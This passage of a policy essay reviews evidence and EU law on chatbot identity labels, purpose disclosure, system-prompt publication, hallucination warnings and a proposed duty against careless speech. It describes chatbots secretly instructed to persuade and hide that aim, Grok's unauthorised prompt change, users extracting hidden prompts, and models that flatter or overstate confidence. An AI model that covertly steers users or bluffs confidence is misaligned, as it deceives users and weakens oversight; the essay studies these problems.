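The identity label had no measurable effect on the shift. After adjusting for differences between policies, the researchers estimated that the label changed the shift by 0.06 points, and they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also didn't make participants feel less warmly towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it. Participants had noticed the label, as 97.8% recalled it afterwards. It had appeared on a card that they had to keep open for at least ten seconds and in a banner throughout the chat.

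The most likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98–99% of participants said they had talked with an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

The longer card began with the same label. It then warned that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion, named the position it would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that one of them was to conceal this aim. The card halved the persuasive effect. Participants who saw it looked harder for flaws in the arguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not noticeably angrier. Nor did they end the conversation early, and they sent slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the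 card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, but their method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average, which makes the effect look more consistent than it is.

The card disclosed the chatbot's aim, method and concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of them made people wary. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to deceive you is by itself a good reason for suspicion, and an openly partisan chatbot would have no such instructions to disclose. The researchers also tested only one model with one set of instructions. They chose the issues because earlier participants had been persuadable on them, although the card worked nearly as well on the less persuadable half of those issues (a reduction of 6.2 points, compared with 7.6). Each participant saw the card only once, and someone who saw it every day might stop reading it, as people do with cookie banners.

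The notice may also have less effect in practice than in the study. Participants gave their final opinions just after being warned that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, and some may have been reluctant to admit that it had succeeded.

A smaller shift in opinion also does not necessarily mean better judgment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people moved, not whether they moved closer to the truth, so some of those who saw the card may have discounted sound arguments. The stronger reason to tell people a chatbot's purpose is that steering them secretly wrongs them even when the resulting belief is true. Someone who reads the notice and is still persuaded has at least made up their own mind, knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

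The identity label can still help people who might really be fooled, such as someone who answers the phone to a human-sounding voice or gets an e-mail from an AI agent. Even then, it may not change what they believe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment in which conversations persuaded people about equally whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. The label's main value in such cases is probably in guarding against impersonation and fraud, which is worth adding one line of text. The evidence is against using it to calibrate trust in ordinary chatbots.

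### What a purpose rule would contain

To make chatbots disclose their purpose, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from Regulation (EU) 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising. The law requires that a political advertisement be labelled as one and name its sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose who sees it, the advertisement must also explain the main criteria and logic behind that choice. The law does not cover AI chatbots, but its requirements would be easy to apply to them. A persuasive chatbot would have to name whoever is paying for it, state the position it argues for and disclose any personal data it uses to tailor its arguments.

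Whoever sets a chatbot's aim should have to write the notice disclosing it. In the experiment, that was the imaginary campaign, not OpenAI, whose model would have argued the other side if instructed to. A campaign that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name is already a provider under Article 50, so it could use the same card to tell users that they are talking to an AI and what it is trying to do. The duty is harder to assign when a business runs its instructions on a chatbot that carries another company's name, because the business knows the aim but the other company controls the screen. A workable rule would require the business to declare the aim and the company to display it.

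It is harder to ensure that the notice is honest. A campaign could instruct its chatbot to win votes and then write in the notice that it is there "to inform you". Asking the chatbot will not reveal this if it has been instructed to hide the aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such notices should be binding and auditable. An inspector would need dated copies of every set of instructions to compare what the chatbot was told on a given day with what its users read. The inspector would also need to hold test conversations, because some aims never appear in the instructions. A chatbot that picks the most persuasive of many possible replies, as some did in the 2025 experiments, could have neutral instructions and still be designed to persuade. The rule should therefore cover the purpose of the whole system, including its training and how it selects replies.

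### Two notices, one easy and one hard

Suppose a city is about to vote on a tram line, and the campaign in favour runs a chatbot. Its notice might read:

> You are chatting with an AI system. Yes to the Tram pays for it and has instructed it to persuade you to vote for the tram line on 12 May. It will give you facts that favour the tram and may leave out others. It uses no personal data about you. You can read its full instructions.

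An inspector can check almost every sentence in the notice. Invoices show who paid, the dated instructions show the aim, and records of what the campaign's software sends to the model show whether that includes personal data. The notice is shorter than the card in the experiment and gives the full instructions only through a link, which most people won't follow. It is unknown whether the notice would work as well as the card.

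A general assistant is harder, because "to help you with whatever you ask" is true and tells the user nothing. It would be more useful to disclose those instructions and interests that would make a reasonable person take an answer differently. Advertising is one. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would let advertisers place advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe. A notice for an imaginary assistant, sold by an imaginary company called Larkfield, might read:

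> You are chatting with an AI from Larkfield. Larkfield earns money from advertisements beside some answers. It has also instructed the AI to suggest Larkfield's calendar and e-mail services when they fit your request. You can read all of the AI's current instructions.

Most people who open the assistant want a recipe or help with a letter, and for them the full notice is clutter. It would be better to show its second sentence only beside answers that carry advertisements, and its third only when someone asks for a calendar. A provider could disclose a political instruction the same way. If it told its assistant to argue about basic income whenever the subject came up, as Velez and colleagues did in their field experiment, the notice would have to appear with the argument.

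But a rule that requires providers to disclose a chatbot's purpose covers only aims that somebody has chosen. If an assistant learned to flatter users because they rated flattering replies more highly, the provider has no instruction to flatter that it could disclose. The same goes for a political slant absorbed from the training text. A provider could report such tendencies once it had measured them, but the rule would not cover them, and a regulator would have to test how the chatbot behaves.

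### Publishing the instructions

The notice for a general assistant ends with a link to its instructions, which works only if the provider publishes them. Grok shows why publication matters. Its off-topic claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025 came from its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's messages. The Decoder (2025) reported xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized" change in the early hours of 14 May. IT-Online quoted the company as saying that the change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

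The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and to invite public comment on every change. It also promised tighter reviews and a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Users noticed the change because it worked so badly. If Grok had slanted its answers only when someone asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer. Published prompts would help expose this subtler steering, but only if they are the prompts in use, which outsiders cannot confirm from GitHub. An employee who evades the internal review can presumably also leave the public copy untouched, so the kind of change that caused the incident might never show up there. A regulator could require an automatic log of every prompt that company staff cannot edit, and let auditors compare the log with the public version.

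Even an accurate prompt explains only part of what a chatbot does. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause.

Some companies also publish the policies behind the prompts. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that increasingly capable systems need a clear public framework. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what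 the model knows and where it is uncertain, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on the model direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

Publishing the Model Spec gives critics a written standard. A user who catches ChatGPT bluffing can point to the value it violated, and outsiders can see when the standard changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, could compare the old and new versions only because OpenAI had published both. He judged them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't show what a model should do in a hard case.

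However, the Spec describes what OpenAI wants, which is not always what its models do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, reports the company's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. OpenAI publishes the document voluntarily and can rewrite it at any time. Users also cannot learn from a general policy whether a business has added its own instructions to the chatbot they are using. For purpose disclosure, the most useful legal duty would be modest, requiring companies to publish the policy, date each version, and report known gaps between the policy and the product.

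### Letting outsiders look inside

Few users will ever read a system prompt, but researchers and auditors can do it for them, and in Europe they are about to gain new rights. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to that group as a "very large online search engine". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so the additional duties do not yet apply in early December 2026.

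From January, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine list the accompanying duties: independent audits, transparency reports, a public archive of the advertisements on ChatGPT, and access to data for researchers. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks or to check whether the company's countermeasures work. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can use whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Public access may be of little use for studying a chatbot, because its answers, unlike public posts on a social network, normally appear only on one person's screen.

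It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new status covers. The designation rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never search the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the designation covers only the retrieval function and leaves out the chat function. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, however, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one. If the Commission disagrees, a researcher could investigate how ChatGPT chooses its sources for a question about an election, but not the answers it gives without searching the web.

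Google's AI Overviews fall under the Act more simply, because they are part of Google Search, which the Commission had already designated. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, is using the new rules to ask Google for data on whether the summaries reduce traffic to other websites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes this as one of the very first requests of its kind. The request is more about the survival of news sites than the accuracy of the summaries, but the same procedure could be used to audit either.

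Other chatbots remain outside this category. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Google and Bing are the only other services that the Commission has designated as very large search engines, and the Act has no separate category for very large AI services. His notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS describe researcher access as "helpful, but not a perfect solution". Before ChatGPT's designation, *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) argued that chatbots that write their own answers fit neither EU law well, because the AI Act mostly regulates products before they reach the market, while the Digital Services Act covers running services but focuses on content that users post. The paper proposed applying both kinds of oversight to any AI system that people use for search, however its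 provider packages it. ChatGPT's designation is a step in that direction, but only for one company.

Such oversight could have let an independent researcher establish how many conversations the change to Grok had affected, so the public would not have had to rely on xAI's account. It would not have stopped the incident, because a periodic risk assessment cannot catch a change that someone makes overnight.

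### What disclosure costs

Companies object that their instructions are trade secrets. This objection looks weak for the best-known chatbots, because some competitors already publish theirs. techyes' copy of a May 2025 news report, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, names xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major companies that had done so. The objection is stronger for a smaller business whose chatbot is little more than a well-written prompt on someone else's model. It could publish a summary of the chatbot's aims and give the full prompt only to an auditor, much as vetted researchers can see internal data that the public cannot.

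Publication can also help people get round a chatbot's safety rules. Someone who knows exactly how a chatbot recognises a request for dangerous information can word the request to avoid detection. Secrecy offers limited protection, though, since users had already tricked chatbots into revealing their prompts, according to the same report. The instructions that matter for persuasion are rarely needed for security, so a company can put "Recommend our own calendar" on the public page and show its rules for spotting bomb-makers only to the auditor.

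Operators who mean to deceive, such as foreign influence campaigns, will not publish the instructions they give their chatbots. Once people expect persuasive chatbots to carry a notice, they may also take a missing notice as a sign of neutrality. Enforcement therefore has to include looking for chatbots that lack a required notice.

Users would pay less attention to notices if they saw too many. The European Commission already worries about banner blindness, where people learn to ignore notices, even when there is only one fact to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their card might become less effective with repetition. This is a good reason to limit purpose notices to particular subjects. Only about 6% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues, so a notice confined to those subjects would rarely interrupt users.

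The most serious drawback of disclosure is the harm it does to campaigns that most people would want to succeed. A health ministry, for example, might use a chatbot to persuade parents who have doubts about a vaccine. In the experiment, disclosure halved the chatbot's effect and damaged the campaign's reputation. Compared with people who had seen only the identity label, participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale in each case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosure could harm governments and other institutions in the same way.

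Disclosure may do less harm to a ministry that has nothing to hide. Participants were judging a campaign that had ordered its chatbot to conceal its aim, whereas a notice reading "The Ministry of Health runs this chatbot to encourage vaccination" would not reveal any concealment. Nobody has yet tested such a notice. Exempting public bodies in the meantime would be a poor solution, because it would let governments persuade their own citizens in secret. In the United States, any legally required notice would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

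## Warning users that an answer may be wrong

Someone who knows that a machine wrote an answer still has to work out whether the answer is right. Reliability warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", are meant to prompt users to consider this. In Italy, three companies now have to show clearer warnings after the competition authority, the AGCM, investigated them for saying too little about hallucinations. Most trials suggest that clearer warnings have only a small effect on how much people check.

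### The Italian cases

The AGCM enforces Italy's Consumer Code, which prohibits unfair commercial practices. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the authority reasons that people make a commercial decision when they choose to use a chatbot, even a free one. They need to know about the risk of hallucination before they choose, so a company that omits or buries this information may be acting unfairly. On this theory, the authority does not have to prove that a particular answer was false or that anybody acted on it.

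DeepSeek, a Chinese company, already had a notice under its text box that read "Generated by AI, for reference only". According to AGCM (2025), the notice appeared in English even when people wrote in Italian. According to AGCM (2026), the French company Mistral pointed to its terms of service and a help-centre page, and argued that everybody knows AI systems hallucinate. NOVA AI, a Turkish service, gives access to several companies' chatbots through one app. The authority was also concerned that customers could not tell whether the app combined the chatbots' answers.

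| Service | Date of decision | Permanent notice, translated | Other undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16 December 2025 | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | A further notice inside medical, legal and financial answers; work to reduce hallucinations |
| Mistral's Le Chat | 17 February 2026 | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more" | Terms of service that warn against using answers as the only source of truth; the whole website in Italian |
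| NOVA AI | 21 April 2026 | "AI answers may be inaccurate. Make sure to check that the information is correct" | A clear statement that it passes on other chatbots' answers without combining them |

The AGCM closed all three cases without finding an infringement and announced the outcomes together on 30 April, in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The undertakings are binding, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. The lawyers' network GALA points out that the undertakings do not bind other providers. However, those providers now know what the authority is likely to accept.

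DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations goes furthest on paper. The company said it would filter its training data more carefully, train its models on specialised question-and-answer pairs and give priority to authoritative sources. But it only has to report that it has taken these steps and, as PPC Land notes, does not have to show that errors have fallen.

The authority called DeepSeek's new banner effective because of its wording, use of Italian, visual prominence and link to the terms of service. It singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies, but cited no tests on users. The change helps Italians who read no English, but nobody can tell from the wording alone how many people will check an answer because of it.

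Mistral's argument also has some merit. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that 81% remembered getting false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month. Most users, then, don't need a banner to learn that chatbots make mistakes. They lack a way to tell which answers are wrong, and a permanent banner doesn't provide one.

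The cases also led to a dispute between regulators. Italy's communications authority, AGCom, considered the chatbots to be search engines and claimed jurisdiction over them under the Digital Services Act. The AGCM disagreed, and compared the two kinds of service by entering "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") in each. Google listed results about a song of that name by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked the same question back. The European Commission's decision in August to classify ChatGPT as a search engine fits AGCom's view better. But it does not necessarily undermine the Italian undertakings, because the AGCM also argued that consumer law applies alongside the Digital Services Act.

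### Where a warning can fail

For a warning to prevent harm, the user has to notice it, doubt the answer, check it, find the error and change course. Researchers usually measure only the last step. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, while few measured whether people had become sceptical or had tried to check the answer.

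Users can stop noticing a permanent banner, and asking them whether a notice influenced them is not a good way to detect this. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short passages of advice and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Passages with a prominent banner scored 3.26 out of 5, and passages with no disclaimer scored 3.12.

Users may also notice the warning but not check the answer. The man with the painkiller could read "Check the answers", agree with it, and still take the tablet because the answer looks sensible and the pharmacy is shut.

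A warning may also lower trust in all of a chatbot's answers, including the correct ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that lowers trust across the board would therefore probably keep people from accepting some wrong answers but also lead them to reject some correct ones.

### Trials of general warnings

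Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw an argument for the other that was attributed to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw ChatGPT's standard warning, prominently displayed. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

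The title of that paper slightly overstates the result. These students were already reluctant to follow ChatGPT, so a warning had little room to reduce their reliance on it, and the wide margin of error could have hidden a sizeable effect in either direction. The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so the trial also can't show whether the students were right to be reluctant.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same warning on a different kind of text, a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, with 603 Americans divided into six groups. The warning made no significant difference to people's trust in AI-generated information or to how far they accepted the article's claims, although with groups of about 100, the study could have missed a small effect.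 A longer passage explaining why AI systems produce falsehoods reduced trust but did not significantly weaken the article's influence.

In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims after people had read it did reduce its influence, but a provider can only correct errors it has found.

Training may not protect people fully either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of instruction in AI, worked through six fictitious cases. Those who received suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but a one-line banner is unlikely to prevent errors that persisted after 20 hours of instruction.

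The most encouraging result for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which compared three interventions and found that only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That reading is hard to reconcile with the result, and the experiment did not measure awareness.

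The researchers recruited 400 Americans to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers made half the advice on the logic questions wrong. One group saw plain advice, a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, a third saw it with doubtful words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that stopped short of giving the answer. The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

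| What participants saw | Switched to wrong advice | Switched to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 66% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| Advice with doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 37% | 58% |

The disclaimer group followed bad advice less often and, if anything, followed good advice more often. But this was one favourable result among three dozen comparisons, and it only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. On the jars, the disclaimer did not significantly improve appropriate reliance. On the logic questions, no group finished with significantly more correct answers. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

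The experiment's conditions also made the disclaimer more likely to work. Participants had to think about each question before they saw any advice, which most chatbot users do not do, and they saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last through months of daily use.

### Wording, highlighting and links

A chatbot can instead express doubt in the answer itself, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Models seldom do this unless prompted. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty even when they were wrong. When asked to state their confidence, they overstated it, and on average 47% of the answers they marked as confident were wrong. Rathi and colleagues later found a far lower figure for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues' explanation, that the people whose ratings shape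 a model's training prefer answers that sound sure, may still hold.

Uncertain wording can change what users do. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment on medical questions in which people's reliance and trust depended heavily on how the chatbot phrased its doubts, but Biswas and Lin saw only a slight effect in real conversations.

Highlighting has the advantage of marking a particular passage. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a word turned red if the model had given it less than roughly a 37% chance of coming next, and pink if the chance was between 37% and 61%. A low probability doesn't necessarily mean that a fact is in doubt, since "large" may get one only because "big" would fit as well, and a false date may get a high probability. Participants found the highlighted advice less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and they relied on it less whether it was right or wrong.

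There is better evidence for linking to sources, which makes answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. The benefit depends on people opening the links. Warren and colleagues interviewed a young woman who said she would click on links but probably wouldn't do the extra work of checking if she were in a rush. When someone is in a rush, links may only make the answer look well researched. An answer can also cite good sources and still be inaccurate, as with Google's health summaries.

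### When a warning is worth having

A warning helps when it stops someone relying on a wrong answer and does harm when it puts someone off a right one. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, it pays when:

e × fall in reliance on wrong answers × loss > (1 − e) × fall in reliance on right answers × benefit

Here the loss is what a wrong answer costs a person who relies on it, and the benefit is what a right answer is worth compared with whatever the person would have done without it. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

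loss ÷ benefit > ((1 − e) ÷ e) × (fall for right answers ÷ fall for wrong answers)

For example, if 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. A warning that reduces reliance on both equally is then worthwhile only if the harm from relying on a wrong answer is more than nine times the benefit of relying on a right one. If the warning instead cuts reliance on wrong answers by 20 percentage points and on right ones by 2, the harm only has to be more than 0.9 times the benefit.

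Warnings that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones become harder to justify as models become more accurate. At an error rate of 2%, such a warning is justified only if the loss from believing a wrong answer is at least 49 times the benefit of believing a right one.

The logic-question results allow a rough comparison of real interventions, still assuming that 10% of answers are wrong. Highlighting cut the following of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so it would be worthwhile if an error did more than seven times as much harm as a right answer did good. For withholding the final answer, the threshold is about 3.8 times. The disclaimer would be worthwhile at any ratio, since people followed slightly more good advice with it. On the jars, though, the disclaimer reduced reliance on bad advice by 11 points and on good advice by 8, counting only people who adopted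 the advice almost entirely, so its threshold there is about 6.5 times. Most of the drops in following right advice are too small to distinguish from chance, and people might react differently to a source that is wrong one time in ten instead of one in two.

Whether a warning is worthwhile therefore depends largely on the question. A wrong answer about mixing medicines could put the man in hospital, while a right one saves him a phone call, so even a blunt warning is probably worthwhile for him. For someone who wants a soup recipe, only one dinner is at stake either way, and the warning is a nuisance. There is some evidence that the ratio of harm from wrong answers to benefit from right ones can be high in medicine. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students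 significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. People with no medical training may gain more from a correct answer than those students did.

The formula also shows why the wording should make checking easy. When the chatbot is right, a warned user who phones a pharmacist to confirm the answer loses only a few minutes, while one who gives up on the answer loses its whole benefit. "Ask a pharmacist before combining these" is therefore a better notice than "answers may contain inaccuracies".

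### Confidence scores and other answer-specific signals

DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers is a step in this direction, because it appears where errors tend to be harmful. But it doesn't distinguish doubtful medical answers from sound ones. A signal that did would work much better, though the largest recent test shows what happens when such a signal is unreliable.

Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta at the time, showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the correct starting dose. Some participants saw a label marking the answer as high or low confidence, or a score of 85% or 30%. The researchers assigned the labels and scores regardless of whether the answer was right.

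On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers received the same two averages, respectively. The labels were unrelated to whether an answer was correct, yet they affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and the researchers found no sign that they had less effect when the answer was wrong. Both effects were small. The experiment measured impressions of a screenshot, not what people would do with their own prescription, and it could not show how well an accurate label works.

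Interviews for the same project also suggest that people may misunderstand confidence scores. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right, and others that 85% of its content was accurate. The score was supposed to guide users' checking, but one woman thought that a very confident chatbot must already have checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

When participants learned the correct answers, trust fell most among those who had seen a high-confidence label on a wrong one. This loss of trust may give providers little reason to be honest in ordinary use, where nobody reveals the correct answer and a user who was confidently misinformed may never find out.

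A confidence score can help if it tracks accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's stated confidence was matched to its actual accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a "doubtful" flag appears on 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and makes people 30 percentage points less likely to rely on a flagged answer. Reliance then falls by 21 points for wrong answers and 1.5 points for right ones. If 10% of answers are wrong, the flag does more good than harm when the loss from relying on a wrong answer is more than about two thirds of the benefit from relying on a right one. For a permanent banner that cut reliance on every answer by 30 points, the loss would have to be more than nine times the benefit.

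But people may read the absence of a flag as approval, so a weak detector could lead more people to act on errors than no detector at all. If a flag lowers reliance on an answer by 30 points, its absence raises reliance by 10 points, and the detector flags only 20% of wrong answers, then reliance on wrong answers rises by 2 points overall (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30).

Methods for detecting wrong answers are improving, but they tend to miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. One method, semantic entropy, asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model is making them up. It will miss a mistake that the model makes every time, perhaps because the mistake is widespread in its training data. Those are also the mistakes that a user is most likely to find repeated elsewhere when checking.

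A rule that forced every chatbot to display a confidence score would therefore be premature. Regulators could reasonably require any provider that displays one to publish how often the answers at each score were right, separately for subjects such as medicine and law, and to explain in plain words what the score means. The Italian authority could easily have asked DeepSeek for similar evidence about its notices. DeepSeek had 90 days to put them in place, which was long enough to test the old and new versions on a few thousand Italians by showing them answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many people caught the errors.

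## Setting standards for accuracy

An accuracy standard makes the provider responsible for preventing wrong answers, while a warning relies on the user to catch them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, looked for such a standard in EU law, found only parts of one, and proposed a new duty.

### Careless speech

The harm they want to prevent is "careless speech". An answer counts as careless speech if it responds to a factual question, an average user would reasonably take it as true, and it has at least one of these faults: it contains a false or invented statement, leaves out vital context, presents one school of thought where several exist, gives no sign of uncertainty, cites nothing, or cites a source that does not support it.

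An answer can therefore be careless even if every sentence in it is true. If a chatbot truthfully tells the man with the painkiller that many people take it with blood pressure tablets, but doesn't mention that the combination can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys, the answer could hurt him.

Wachter and colleagues blame providers, not the software, for this carelessness. Providers train their models to be truthful, but also to be helpful, safe and popular, and truthfulness doesn't take priority when these aims conflict. Unlike disinformation, careless speech doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive.

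The immediate harm of an inaccurate answer is that someone is misinformed. Wachter and colleagues worry more about slow damage to shared knowledge as chatbots repeat the most common view of a subject, minority accounts fade, and errors enter the text used to train later models. One of their examples is already a practical danger, because models sometimes invent the same software package repeatedly, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

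The evidence for the wider damage is weaker. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which models got worse when trained on other models' output, but these mostly involved images. They also cite the Scots-language Wikipedia, much of which an American teenager wrote by looking up English words in a dictionary. That case shows how errors can survive in a trusted source that few experts read, but a chatbot did not cause those errors.

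### What the law already requires

Several occupations in Europe have duties of truthfulness. Advertisers must not mislead consumers, journalists are expected to provide reliable information, and scientists must not fabricate results. But these duties are tied to particular jobs, and a general chatbot performs tasks from many jobs without being a member of any profession. Wachter and colleagues give the example of medical advice. The law regulates doctors and, to some extent, medical websites, but a medical chatbot doesn't clearly fit either category, because it draws on the same kind of material as a website and gives personal advice like a doctor.

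Human rights law doesn't fill the gap. It mainly binds public bodies, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to protection from false content as such.

Data protection law comes closer to setting a standard for accuracy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report that regulators in several countries now apply this accuracy principle to chatbots. Sweden's regulator, for example, recommends looking up sources before answering, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. The campaign group noyb has used the principle against chatbot providers, including in the case of a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered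 his children.

The principle is a poor basis for a general accuracy standard because it covers only information about identifiable people, so it would not apply to a false claim about the painkiller. It is also hard to apply to a language model, which, unlike a database, has no single entry for the Norwegian man that can be corrected. The provider may instead have to block the false story or have the chatbot look him up.

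Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level. High-risk uses include recruitment, criminal justice and immigration, so the rule covers a general chatbot only when someone uses it for such a purpose. The EU has moved to delay the high-risk rules. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document and test them, but Wachter and colleagues found that none of these duties requires the models to give truthful answers.

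They also doubted that the Digital Services Act would apply to companies such as OpenAI. ChatGPT has since been designated a search engine, so the Act now applies to at least its search function. Their other objection still stands: a subtly one-sided answer is neither illegal content nor disinformation, the problems the Act was mainly written to address.

The precedent they find most promising is a German case about Google's autocomplete, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a businessman's name. Google's software based the suggestions on other people's searches, not on facts. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that users still expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name, and that Google was responsible because its own program had made the link. Google did not have to screen suggestions in advance, but once it knew of an infringement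 it had to prevent a repeat. Extending the ruling to chatbots would be a large step, because it rested on damage to one man's reputation, and most careless speech has no identifiable victim.

### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would cover both general chatbots and specialised products built on the same models. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth" (reference information accepted as correct), draw on diverse and representative sources, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do so. They would have to consult local stakeholders on especially contentious subjects. The public would also have a say in how providers retrain their models and which subjects they restrict.

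Wachter and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should establish what is true through open debate, without coercion or deception, in which anyone can object. Under this approach, a regulator would examine how a chatbot supports its claims. No single body, public or private, would decide what is true. That avoids some of the danger of an official truth, though a government would still enforce the procedure.

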